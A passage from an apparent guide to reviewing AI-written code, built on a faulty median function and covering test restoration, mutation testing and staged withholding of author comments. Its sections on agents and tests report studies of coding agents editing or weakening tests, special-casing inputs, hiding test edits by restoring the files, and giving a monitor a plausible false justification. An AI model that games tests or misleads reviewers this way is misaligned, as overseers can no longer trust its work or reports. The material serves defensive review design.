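The single letter `s` would also remove the false claim, but it gives the reviewer less information, and one-letter names made Gemini stricter.

The following function carries out the first half of step 6 for ordinary local variables, one function at a time. Here `new_names` is the list of changes, in this case `{"checked": "sorted_values"}`:

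```python
import ast

def same_after_renaming(original, renamed, new_names):
    tree = ast.parse(original)
    names = [n for n in ast.walk(tree) if isinstance(n, ast.Name)]
    assert not {n.id for n in names} & set(new_names.values())
    assert len(set(new_names.values())) == len(new_names)
    for n in names:
        n.id = new_names.get(n.id, n.id)
    return ast.dump(tree) == ast.dump(ast.parse(renamed))
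```

The two assertions guard against name collisions. If a new name is already in use, or if two variables get the same new name, the program could overwrite one value with another, and comparing the trees alone would not detect it. The function doesn't cover renamed helper functions or names that the program looks up as text, so running the tests is still necessary.

### What renaming leaves behind

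Even with neutral names, the code shows how its author understood the task. The median function has a single return statement and no branches, so the author evidently treated lists of odd, even and zero length alike. A reviewer may accept that the median is always one item from the list, and check only whether the code picks the right position.

The choice of algorithm can have a similar effect. Sorting a list and taking the middle item is a familiar way to find a median, and it is correct for lists of odd length. A reviewer who recognises the pattern may assume that it is correct for all lists.

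The cases an author handles can also distract a reviewer from the ones the author missed. If the author had added branches for lists with one item and lists that contain text, the function would look more thorough, and the missing branch for even lengths would be easier to overlook. An operator can't remove these hints without rewriting the program, and the reviewer would then be judging code that won't be used.

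## Checking the tests that come with the code

Tests, like comments and names, express the author's view. The author chose the input and the expected value, so a pass only shows that the code does what the author expected. A pass looks like stronger evidence than a comment because it comes from running the code.

In the median submission, the expected value 3 repeats the docstring's false claim about lists of even length. A reviewer who sees the names `test_even_length` and `test_empty_list` among the passing tests may also assume that the code handles both special cases in the specification.

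### Kinds of misleading test

Authors sometimes write a test by running the program and using its output as the expected value. Programmers do this deliberately to detect whether later changes alter old behaviour, but such a test always passes on the code it came from, even if that code is wrong. The edited `test_even_length` is no better as a check that the code is correct.

Other tests can hardly fail. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) says that a test has an explicit oracle if it contains a check that can make it fail when the behaviour is wrong. A test without one fails only if the code crashes. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) calls an assertion weak if it checks only that something exists, that a condition holds or that a value has a certain type, and strong if it checks for a specific output or change of state. The edited `test_empty_list` has an explicit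 oracle, but it passes if `median([])` crashes for any reason and fails only if the call returns a value.

An author can also weaken, skip or delete an older test. A weakened test keeps its name and its place in the file, so it still seems as trustworthy as the version earlier reviewers approved. Both median tests are examples, and `test_even_length` is worse because it now accepts a wrong answer and rejects the right one. A skipped test stays in the file, often with the author's reason for skipping it, but a deleted test leaves no trace in the finished files.

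| Kind of test | What the finished files show | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the code's behaviour | An ordinary test that passes | Work out the expected value from the specification |
| Unable to fail, or nearly so | An ordinary test that passes | Run it on code that should fail |
| Weakened | An ordinary test that passes | Compare it with the last approved version |
| Skipped | A marker, perhaps with a reason | List the skipped tests before and after the change |
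| Deleted | Nothing | List all tests before and after the change |

### What agents do to tests in ordinary projects

Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Coding agents took part in 18,375 of them. Of the existing test methods that these pull requests modified, 0.79% (458) lost their explicit oracle when an agent was involved, compared with 0.49% (1,658) when no agent was detected.

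The difference doesn't show that agents weaken tests more often than people do. Most of the losses occurred in a few projects. The researchers' statistical model estimates that agents remove oracles much less often than people in a typical project, but more often in about 22% of projects. Some of the losses may also be harmless, because a programmer can move a check into a shared helper function, and the researchers did not inspect the cases by hand. They conclude that their data don't settle the question.

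More importantly for a reviewer, the figures leave out edits like those in the median submission, because both edited tests still have an oracle and wouldn't count as a loss. They would belong to a much larger group, the tests that had at least one assertion removed or rewritten. In a typical project, these made up about 14% of modified test methods, both with and without agents. Many of those edits must be ordinary maintenance, but the study can't show how many made a test accept wrong behaviour. It also covers only merged pull requests, so it misses any weakened tests that led a maintainer to reject the change.

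In a typical project, pull requests with agents were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely than people's to add a test, 5 to 8 points less likely to modify one and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. An operator will therefore spend much of the time checking new tests, which have no earlier version to compare them with.

By simple measures, agents' new tests are about as good as people's. Milanese and colleagues found no explicit oracle in 6.4% of the test methods added with agents, against 10.6% of the others. *Beyond Test Presence* also found that agents' and people's assertions were similar in strength, although the researchers recognised no pattern in 11.58% of agents' assertions, against 1.46% of people's. Agents may rely more on mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents'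 commits to tests added mocks, against 26% of other commits. A test with many mocks can pass because the stand-ins behave as the author expected, even if the real components don't. Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in how often individual test methods create mocks, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

A more common problem is that the new tests don't run the new code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran projects' tests with and without the agent's test changes, and measured how many of the agent's new lines of code the tests executed. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the test changes raised this coverage in only 35.9% of the Java cases (23 of 64) and 22.5% of the Python cases (136 of 605). In some of the Java cases, coverage couldn't rise because the existing tests already ran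 every new line. That was rare in Python, where about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain added tests that exercised other code.

Error-handling code was tested least. Tests never ran 81% of the new Python lines in blocks that catch errors, or 86% of the Java ones, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo et al., 2026) found a similar gap in 14,320 tests written by four models. Those tests concentrated on normal inputs and left unusual values and error paths unchecked, even for simple functions. Tests written by people have the same bias. A long list of passing tests is therefore weakest as evidence about unusual inputs and errors, where a specification's special cases tend to be.

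Agents in training tamper with tests more often than the merged pull requests suggest. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reviews one model's attempts at tasks built from real pull requests. The model tampered with a test oracle in 3.69% of attempts and with the surrounding test machinery in 8.25%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.79%, which counts modified test methods rather than whole attempts. The training also rewarded the model for passing tests. Attempts with a tampered oracle succeeded less often than average (47% against 60%), perhaps because the model resorted to tampering when stuck.

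### What agents do when honest work cannot pass

When code fails a test, its author has a reason to edit the test. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what agents do when no honest solution can pass. They altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task description, either by changing one expected value or by adding an assertion that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated.

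*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated part of this experiment with newer models. The table gives rates from both studies. The project tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in open-source software, and the single functions come from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. "Special-casing" means the code treats a tested input differently from all others.

| Date of study | Model | Impossible tasks | Runs that passed | Usual method |
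|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | Projects, one value changed | 76% | Special-casing |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | Projects, contradictory tests | 54% | Mixed |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Projects, contradictory tests | 50% | Editing tests |
| October 2025 | o3 | Projects, contradictory tests | 49% | Mixed |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | Single functions, one value changed | 2.9% | Not reported |
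| November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Single functions, one value changed | 43% | Special-casing |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Single functions, one value changed | 5.6% | Special-casing |
| November 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Single functions, one value changed | 3.3% | Special-casing |

The Claude models in the 2025 study edited tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs on the contradictory project tasks. For Opus 4.1, that is about 40% of all its runs on those tasks. This is far higher than any rate in the merged pull requests, but unlike most real tasks, the ones in these experiments can't be passed honestly. The rates are best read as a warning about what may happen when an agent faces a test it can't satisfy, such as one that is out of date.

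The table can't establish a trend over time, because the two studies gave their agents different tools and the 2026 study had no project tasks, where cheating was most common in 2025. How agents cheat matters as much as how often they do it. None of the Claude 5.5 models left an edited test in the final files, although in at least three runs Sonnet edited a test, ran it and then restored the original. An operator who only compared the old and new test files would have found nothing wrong in any of those submissions. Running the code on inputs that the author has not seen exposes special-casing.

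Simple changes to the author's setup helped limit cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only prevented edits to them without hurting honest work, though it did not stop other kinds of cheating. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. When Ghosh added the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" to Sonnet's instructions, the number of cheating runs on 60 tasks fell from 22 to 1, and Sonnet's success on solvable tasks hardly changed.

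It also helps to ask the author for a final report. When Ghosh did this, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 cheating runs examined. Without the request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52. The operator can read the report without breaking the information barrier, as long as the reviewer doesn't see it.

### Whether reviewers recognise a wrong expectation

A human reviewer can read a test and still miss a wrong expectation. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion about its result. The programmers approved 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′, the measure used earlier for model judges) of only about 0.6. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

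One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion looked plausible but kept duplicates from the first list. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, it required `[1, 1]` instead of `[1]`. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

Comments that explained the assertions did not improve accuracy. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required were the most harmful. They raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment, and accuracy was significantly lower than with complete comments. Programmers who wrongly approved an incorrect assertion took an average of 97 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for those who caught the error. When ten other programmers thought aloud about similar assertions, they justified most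 of their rejections with a specific input on which the assertion would fail. This supports the earlier advice to require an input with every rejection.

These assertions described general properties of a result, which are harder to read than a specific example like `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3`. On the other hand, the programmers could assume the code was right, which a reviewer can't do.

No published experiment seems to compare model reviewers that see the author's tests with reviewers that don't. In the nearest work, Zhao and colleagues had model judges compare pairs of unit tests as well as pairs of programs. They varied cues in the prompt, but not whether the judges saw the author's tests. A distracting cue lowered one GPT-based judge's accuracy on tests from 77.46% to 62.51%, so models' judgements of tests are at least easy to disturb.

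The case for hiding the tests rests on indirect evidence. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) gave models programming problems with and without the tests. With the tests in the prompt, the models solved 213 to 230 problems that they had not solved without them. When the prompt also told them not to use the tests, the gain was almost the same, at 211 to 227. Those models were writing code, and the tests were correct, so the result is only weak evidence of how far a wrong test would mislead a reviewer. But it suggests that a model can't simply ignore a test it has read, and that an operator who wants a verdict unaffected by the tests should withhold them.

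### Restoring, running and probing the tests

The procedure below requires access to the last approved version of the project. For the median example, suppose this version contained the two original tests and a stub, a placeholder function that only raises Python's `NotImplementedError`. The author then replaced the stub with the faulty function and edited the tests.

#### Separate the changes to tests from the changes to code

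Dipongkor and colleagues did this by file name and folder, which works in most projects. In Python, the test changes usually include everything under `tests/` and files named `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`. The operator should add whatever affects how the tests run: shared setup files such as `conftest.py`, stored sample outputs, the settings in `pytest.ini` or `pyproject.toml`, and the scripts that start the tests automatically. Examples in docstrings also count as tests if the project runs them.

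For the median submission, the separated test changes are short:

```diff
 def test_even_length():
-    assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
+    assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3

 def test_empty_list():
-    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
+    with pytest.raises(Exception):
         median([])
```

The lines marked with a minus are the originals.

#### Restore the earlier tests and their configuration

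The operator combines the submitted code with the approved tests in a separate copy of the project. With the version-control program Git, this takes three commands, where `SUBMITTED` and `APPROVED` stand for the two versions:

```sh
git worktree add --detach ../review SUBMITTED
cd ../review
git restore --source=APPROVED -- tests/ pytest.ini
```

The last command brings back deleted test files, undoes edits and removes test files that the author added. The configuration matters because a changed setting can prevent a test from running even if the test is untouched. In a file like `pyproject.toml`, the operator should restore only the test settings, since the file may also list libraries that the new code needs.

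Comparing the lists of tests before and after the change is also useful. The command `pytest --collect-only -q` lists them, and `pytest -rsx` reports which ones the runner skipped or expected to fail. The median submission passes this check even though the contents of its tests changed, because both versions have the same two test names and skip nothing.

#### Run old and new tests on old and new code

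A test that passes on the old code can't show that the new code does anything new. When the Qwen team builds training tasks, it requires the tests to fail before the fix and pass after it. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise runs a benchmark's tests on the unchanged project to find those that verify nothing about a submission.

| Test | Stub | Submitted function | Correct function |
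|---|---|---|---|
| Original `test_even_length` (2.5) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Original `test_empty_list` (`ValueError`) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Edited `test_even_length` (3) | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Edited `test_empty_list` (any exception) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last column is for explanation, since an operator usually won't have a correct version. The other two columns are enough to expose both edits. The submitted function fails both original tests and passes both edited ones, so the tests pass only because the author edited them. The edited `test_empty_list` also passes on the stub, which contains no working code, because `NotImplementedError` is an exception too.

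A new test can legitimately pass on the old code if it checks behaviour that the change was supposed to leave alone. An old test may fail even though the new code is correct, because the author had good reason to rename a function that the test calls. In that case, someone other than the author should update the name in the test and leave the expected value as it was.

The operator can also measure which lines the tests execute, with and without the author's changes, to find new tests that never reach the new code. But high coverage doesn't mean the tests' expectations are right. For example, the edited `test_even_length` alone executes every line of the median function, which has two faults.

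Code must pass the restored tests, but it can pass them and still be wrong. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 submissions that had passed the fixed tests of five benchmarks. They wrote further tests from each task's requirements, kept only those that a known correct solution passed, and found that 34.4% of the submissions violated a requirement. Neither of the original median tests uses a list of odd length, so they would miss an error that affects only such lists. The reviewer therefore still has to devise inputs from the specification.

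#### Require a reason from the specification for each changed expectation

For every expected value that differs from the approved version, the operator should ask which clause of the specification requires the new value, and for every deleted test, which clause no longer applies.

| Test | Approved expectation | Author's expectation | Specification requires | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `test_even_length` | 2.5 | 3 | The mean of 2 and 3, which is 2.5 | Keep the approved test |
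| `test_empty_list` | `ValueError` | Any exception | `ValueError` | Keep the approved test |

The edit to `test_empty_list` is easier to excuse, because the new version accepts the right behaviour as well as the wrong one. The operator should still reject the edit, because the test no longer catches the bug.

A good explanation is not enough, because a model can accept one for behaviour that the specification doesn't require. In *ImpossibleBench*, a monitor model read the records of agents' work to look for cheating. One task was to stop relying on outdated option names, but the altered test required the program to prefer an outdated one. Claude Opus 4.1 complied with the test and described its choice as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted this as legitimate. A rule that accepts only a clause of the specification as a reason would have excluded this explanation, because no clause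 required that behaviour. A person or model other than the reviewer should check the reasons, so that the reviewer doesn't read the author's justifications before judging the code.

#### Insert small faults

The new tests may have acceptable expected values and still check very little. *Mutation testing* measures how much they check. The operator introduces one small fault into a copy of the code, runs the tests and sees whether any fail. Tools such as mutmut for Python and PIT for Java automate this, and limiting it to the changed lines keeps the amount of computation manageable.

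The table shows four such faults in the submitted median function. The shortest version of the function sorts the list into `s` and returns `s[len(s) // 2]`.

| Inserted fault | Result for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | Do the edited tests fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the item one place earlier | 2 | Yes |
| Leave out the sorting | 3 | No |
| Use `(len(s) + 1) // 2` as the position | 3 | No |
| Raise a `TypeError` for an empty list | 3 | No |

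The tests miss the lack of sorting because their only non-empty list is already sorted. They miss the wrong position because it matters only for lists of odd length. One more test, checking that `median([3, 1, 2])` returns 2, would detect both faults. Without sorting, the function returns 1 for that list, and with the wrong position it returns 3. The restored `test_empty_list` would fail on the `TypeError`.

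Some undetected changes don't reveal a gap in the tests, because they leave the program's behaviour the same. A more serious limitation is that mutation testing assumes the tests' current expectations are correct. The edited `test_even_length` detects the fault in the table's top row, although its own expected value is wrong. If someone repaired the function to return 2.5, this test would fail, as if the repair were a fault. Shi and colleagues also point out that an overall mutation score doesn't identify which required behaviours the tests leave unchecked. The operator should therefore compare the expectations with the specification before inserting faults, and should look at the faults that went undetected instead of at the score.

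#### Hide the author's tests until the first verdict

For the first verdict, the reviewer receives the specification, the cleaned copy of the code, the restored tests and their results. The operator withholds the author's new and edited tests and the fact that the submission passed them. When the operator releases them depends on the next stage of the review.

The median reviewer then starts with two failing tests instead of two passing ones. Both tests match the specification, so the reviewer has good grounds to reject the function.

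Hiding the tests can make the reviewer overlook a case that a good new test would have pointed to. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. The restored tests can also be wrong, especially if the same author wrote them for an earlier change, so the reviewer should check their expected values against the specification too.

### When the edited test is right

Tests have to change when requirements do. Suppose the specification's owner has confirmed that the billing system accepts only values from the list, and has replaced the second clause with "For a list of even length it returns the upper of the two middle values." The expected value for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` is now 3, so the author's edit to `test_even_length` is correct and the original test is out of date.

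An operator who treated the restored tests as final would now reject correct behaviour. The earlier steps prevent this if the operator uses the current specification. The original test still fails on the submitted code, but a clause in the specification now supports the changed expectation. Someone other than the author can then update the approved tests to expect 3, and the reviewer receives that version.

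The owner has to change the specification before anyone approves the test. If the specification were changed afterwards to match the edited test, the author would have set the requirement. Each edit also needs its own reason. The new clause doesn't mention empty lists, so the change from `ValueError` to `Exception` is still unjustified, and the function still fails the restored `test_empty_list`.

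Deleting a test can be just as legitimate, for example when the feature it checked no longer exists. Milanese and colleagues found that agents' pull requests deleted fewer tests than other pull requests, and that the difference was smallest for tests linked to the code being changed. This is consistent with agents deleting tests mainly when the change requires it. The operator can confirm that a deletion is legitimate by finding the clause that the owner removed.

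A test can also become misleading when a requirement changes and nobody updates the test. Milanese and colleagues describe a benchmark in which three coding agents could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents relied on failing tests to find what to fix. If the owner decided that an empty list should raise a `TypeError`, the loose version of `test_empty_list` would still pass with the old `ValueError`, and no failure would show that the code needed to change. When a clause changes, the operator should therefore look up every test that covers it, including the ones that pass.

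## Holding the author's material back and releasing it in stages

Stripping comments removes true ones along with false ones, and hiding the author's tests can keep a useful case from the reviewer. An operator can avoid both losses by *quarantining* this material, which means withholding it until the reviewer has reached a verdict and then releasing it as unverified claims.

### The three stages

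1. *Code alone.* The reviewer receives the specification, the stripped code with neutral names, and the results of the restored tests. It records a verdict and its confidence. For each fault it gives the clause, an input, the required result and the actual result. A script saves this record where the reviewer can't change it.
2. *Claims.* The reviewer receives the author's comments and docstrings as a numbered list, one claim per entry, under a heading that says nobody has verified them. For each claim it answers two questions: does the code do this, and does the specification require it?
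3. *Tests.* The reviewer receives the author's new and edited tests with their results, and names the clause that supports each expected value.

Praise stays out of the list for good because it contains nothing to check, and needed facts have already gone to the specification's owner.

After seeing the author's claims or tests, the reviewer may change its verdict only if it cites a line of code, a clause of the specification, or the result of running the code on a stated input. The author's statements don't count as evidence, and neither does passing a test unless the specification supports the test's expected value. A script can enforce part of this by rejecting any change of verdict that lacks a citation and by running the code on the stated input.

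For the median function, the record might look like this:

| Released material | What the reviewer should record |
|---|---|
| Code alone, with two failing restored tests | Reject: `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives 3 instead of 2.5, and `[]` raises `IndexError` instead of `ValueError` |
| Claim 1: "Return the median of values" | False for lists of even length |
| Claim 2: "For even lengths, returns the upper middle value" | True of the code, but contradicts the specification |
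| Claim 3: claim 2 is "as specified" | False |
| The author's two edited tests, both passing | No clause supports the expected 3 or the acceptance of any exception |

Here the later stages change nothing. They would matter more if the project had no earlier tests and the reviewer had approved the function after trying only `[1, 2, 2, 3]`, which gives 2 under either rule. Claim 2 could then lead the reviewer to try `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, get 3, and change its verdict to a rejection. The rule for changing verdicts allows this because the evidence is a clause and a result. It doesn't allow the reviewer to change a rejection to an approval on the basis of the words "as specified" in the docstring.

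### Why forensic scientists look at the evidence first

The order matters because people who know the expected answer tend to find support for it, especially in ambiguous evidence. After the Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield. The first examiner had marked seven points on the print from the scene. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports that the examiner then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on a fixed order of work, partly because of this error.

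*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed such an order for DNA analysis. A case manager, who knows the case, keeps the suspect's DNA profile from the analyst. The analyst first determines which genetic variants the crime-scene sample contains, how many people contributed to it and how likely it is that the test missed something, and writes down which variants would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profiles of people whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and calculates how common the remaining possible profiles are. The analyst sees the suspect's profile last. In code review, the code corresponds to the crime-scene sample and the author's account of it to the suspect's profile.

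The 2008 proposal let analysts change their first interpretation freely as long as they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggested limits such as capping the number of changes, allowing additions but not deletions, or having another examiner do a blind review when someone revises a confident judgement.

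These limits suit code review well. After reading the author's claims, a reviewer can freely add faults to its report. If it proposes withdrawing a fault, a fresh reviewer that hasn't seen the claims can decide based on the code, the specification and the disputed input.

### Whether staging protects the final verdict

The evidence for withholding information is better than the evidence for releasing it late. When the biologist Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, Krane and colleagues pointed to other fields. They later described a 1984 experiment in which six document examiners compared forged cheques with one suspect's handwriting after receiving potentially biasing information. Four wrongly identified the suspect as the forger. Six other examiners, who received no such information, correctly cleared all three of their suspects. But the groups also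 differed in the number of suspects, and the experiment did not test releasing the information late.

Two preregistered experiments tested late release directly, and it failed in both. In *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), 308 people, most with no experience of the task, scored a fictitious offender's risk of reoffending on a standard scale. They then said how far their own assessment would depart from the score. Some participants also read irrelevant details that made the man seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

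| When participants read the irrelevant details | Share who departed from the risk score |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |
| After using the scale | 72% |

In *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 participants scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its credibility. Background information didn't affect the scores, but it strongly affected the final judgement, and releasing it late didn't protect against this effect.

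Critics of the risk experiment argued that irrelevant information should never reach the assessor, and that telling participants the correct score made the task unrealistic. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere reply that real assessors get little guidance on which information to consider and often use irrelevant details. They also accept that other parts of the method, such as documenting each change, still need testing.

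Participants in the risk experiment had to explain their assessments, and 53 of the 103 who read the details late used such details to justify a higher risk. Asking for reasons was not enough to prevent bias, because participants could draw their reasons from the biasing material. An operator should therefore restrict which reasons can change a verdict, as the quarantine rule does, although neither experiment tested such a restriction.

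The results also support leaving praise out altogether. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) rates information from 1 to 5 on how strongly it can bias an examiner, how subjective it is and how irrelevant it is to the task. Another examiner's decision about the same material scores 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance. A comment such as "Verified: handles all edge cases" gives a model reviewer the same kind of information.

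### One continuing reviewer or two fresh ones

Model code review differs from forensic science in several ways, most of which help the operator. A reviewer can judge code without reading its comments, whereas a fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print. Running the code can also settle many disputes that an examiner would have to decide by judgement. Finally, an operator can restart the same model with no memory of the author's claims, but a human examiner can't forget the suspect's profile.

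One way to run the stages is to keep a single reviewer in the same conversation throughout. This is cheaper, and the reviewer can use a claim to follow up an earlier doubt. But because its first verdict is still in the conversation, it may defend that verdict or read the code less carefully the second time. In Song's experiment, a second review in the original session scored lower than a review in a fresh one.

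In the other arrangement, one fresh instance sees only the code, another sees the code with the author's claims, and neither sees the other's verdict. This follows the practice of blind verification in forensic science. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that examiners who know a colleague's conclusion tend to agree with it.

Two fresh instances can also disagree by chance, so a single disagreement doesn't show that the comments caused it. Models vary between runs, and human experts are inconsistent too. In one study that Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite, fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time.

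Neither Thornton nor the forensic experiments compared these two arrangements. Two fresh instances seem better for important code, because the second opinion should not depend on the first. A continuing reviewer is adequate for checking a list of claims if the operator keeps the reviewer's first verdict separately.

### What Thornton's two passes caught

Thornton tested a two-pass version in which each model reviewed a program once with its comments and once without. A flaw counted as found if the model found it in either pass. Detection averaged 96.1% across four models, and the method recovered 20 of the 57 misses used to compare defences. It cost twice as much as a single review.

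Much of this gain may have nothing to do with comments. A flaw counts as detected if either pass finds it, so reviewing the same text twice would also raise detection if the model's answers varied. Thornton reports no such control. Stripping alone recovered 17 of the 57 misses, so the pass with comments can have added little. Against the fairer baseline used earlier for stripping, two passes gained about 1.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.8 for GPT-5.2 and 2.1 for DeepSeek. With scanner findings, the first two models matched their two-pass detection rates in a single pass.

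Thornton recommends two passes for authentication, cryptographic and payment code. But the study didn't measure false alarms, and accepting a finding from either pass can only increase them.

### When extra catches are worth extra alarms

An invented example shows what is at stake. Two passes review 100 faulty programs and 100 sound ones:

| Rule for flagging a program | Faulty programs flagged | Sound programs flagged |
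|---|---|---|
| Pass without comments | 88 | 12 |
| Pass with comments | 90 | 10 |
| Either pass flags it | 95 | 18 |
| Both passes flag it | 83 | 4 |

The last row follows from the others, since 88 + 90 − 95 = 83 and 12 + 10 − 18 = 4.

The "either" rule should be compared with the better single pass. It catches 5 more faulty programs in 100 and raises 8 more alarms on sound ones. If *p* is the share of submissions that are faulty, then

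extra alarms per extra catch = 0.08 × (1 − *p*) ÷ (0.05 × *p*)

The last column below assumes that each false alarm takes someone 20 minutes to dismiss.

| Share faulty | Extra catches per 1,000 submissions | Extra alarms per 1,000 | Alarms per extra catch | Time spent per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 40 | 1.6 | 32 minutes |
| 20% | 10 | 64 | 6.4 | about 2 hours |
| 5% | 2.5 | 76 | 30.4 | about 10 hours |

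At a 20% fault rate, the extra catches are worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than about two hours of work plus the price of the additional passes. A missed fault almost certainly costs that much in a payment system, but it may not in a script that someone will run once.

In this example, the "either" rule doesn't make the reviewer better at telling faulty code from sound code. Sensitivity (d′) is about 2.56 both for the better pass alone and for the combined rule. The second pass only makes the review stricter, and a stricter prompt might do the same in a single pass. So a detection rate without a false alarm rate, like Thornton's, can't show that two passes are worthwhile.

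It is more useful to treat disagreement as a reason to investigate. With 1,000 submissions, 200 of them faulty, the two passes would give these results:

| Result | Submissions | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 198 | 166 | 84% |
| Only one flags it | 136 | 24 | 18% |
| Neither flags it | 666 | 10 | 1.5% |

The operator can reject programs that both passes flag, after the usual check of the evidence. When only one pass flags a program, someone should run the program on the input that pass gave and compare the result with the specification. If this settled every disagreement correctly, the review would catch 95% of the faulty programs and reject only 4% of the sound ones. Some disagreements will be harder to settle, because some faults, such as those that depend on timing, don't show up in a single run.

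### Using mismatches to find faults

Once the reviewer has recorded its first verdict, a false comment can become useful. What a claim suggests depends on both the code and the specification:

| Fits the code? | Fits the specification? | Example for the submitted median function | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Returns the middle value for odd lengths" | No fault here |
| Yes | No | "Returns the upper middle value for even lengths" | The author misread the specification |
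| No | Yes | "Raises `ValueError` for an empty list" | The code has a fault the author didn't notice |
| No | No | "Returns the lower middle value for even lengths" | The comment is out of date or careless, and the code needs its own check |

A tool that compares only comments with code would miss the misreading in the actual docstring.

A model that checks documentation against code needs narrow instructions. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) found that simply asking a language model to compare the two flagged over 90% of functions as inconsistent, in large part because the models reported details the documentation had naturally left out as errors. The paper's method focuses on statements that are incorrect rather than incomplete, which cut the share of functions flagged from 98% to 14% and raised the F1 score from 0.22 to 0.77. The paper estimates that at least 11% of code and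 documentation pairs in four programming languages contain an inconsistency error, so such a search should find something in most large projects. The instructions should therefore ask the reviewer whether the code contradicts the documentation, and for an input that shows the contradiction.

Some tools also repair the comment. *CCISolver* uses a small, cheap model to scan for mismatches and calls a large one only to fix the comments it flags. The scan would suit a large submission, but the repair should wait until the review is over. If a tool changed "Raises `ValueError` for an empty list" to "Raises `IndexError`" to match the code, the reviewer would lose the clue to the fault.

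Results from 2026 suggest that models check claims much better when they have evidence to check them against. Yang and colleagues' detector, which could read the logs, found most of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports, while even the best model in *CRJudgeBench* missed most of the invalid review comments. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is a good reason to let the reviewer run the code to check each claim.

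### How quarantine breaks down

A file name such as `median_verified.py` can reveal the author's opinion to the reviewer too early. So can an error message such as "unreachable: input already validated", which stays in the code because it is part of the program's behaviour. The operator can give the file a neutral name in the reviewer's copy and label the message as the author's text.

Test output can also leak the author's material, though less obviously. When an error occurs inside a function, pytest normally prints that function's source up to the failing line. If the operator runs the restored `test_empty_list` on the original median function, the failure report will show the docstring, the comment and the name `checked`. The option `--tb=line` reduces each failure to one line, which for this test gives the file, line 8 and the `IndexError`. Krane and colleagues warned of a similar risk,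 that human case managers may accidentally reveal information to the analyst.

The first verdict can also end up having no influence on the final one. Ulery and colleagues used software that made 170 fingerprint examiners mark features on the crime-scene print before they saw the print to compare it with. The examiners still added or deleted features in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a second look can reveal real features. But in the one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the other print. An operator should therefore report the first and final verdicts side by side, and have someone read every case that changed from rejection to approval.

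The reviewer may request the hidden text or open it without asking. If it can read the project's files or version history, telling it not to look is weak protection, so the operator should give it a copy of the project without the original comments or the history. Requests are still worth recording because they often point to a gap in the specification. For example, if the reviewer requests the docstring to find out whether the median must be a value from the list, the operator should send that question to the specification's owner and keep the docstring hidden. If the owner can't answer yet, the reviewer should mark the point as undecided in its first verdict.

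## Testing whether the barrier works in your own review process

The published measurements come from other teams' models, prompts and programs, and they disagree about how much comments matter. An operator can find out how much they matter in one review process by running a paired experiment. The reviewer judges versions of each program that differ only in author framing, using programs the team already knows to be right or wrong, and the operator counts the verdicts that change.

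### Choosing programs from the team's history

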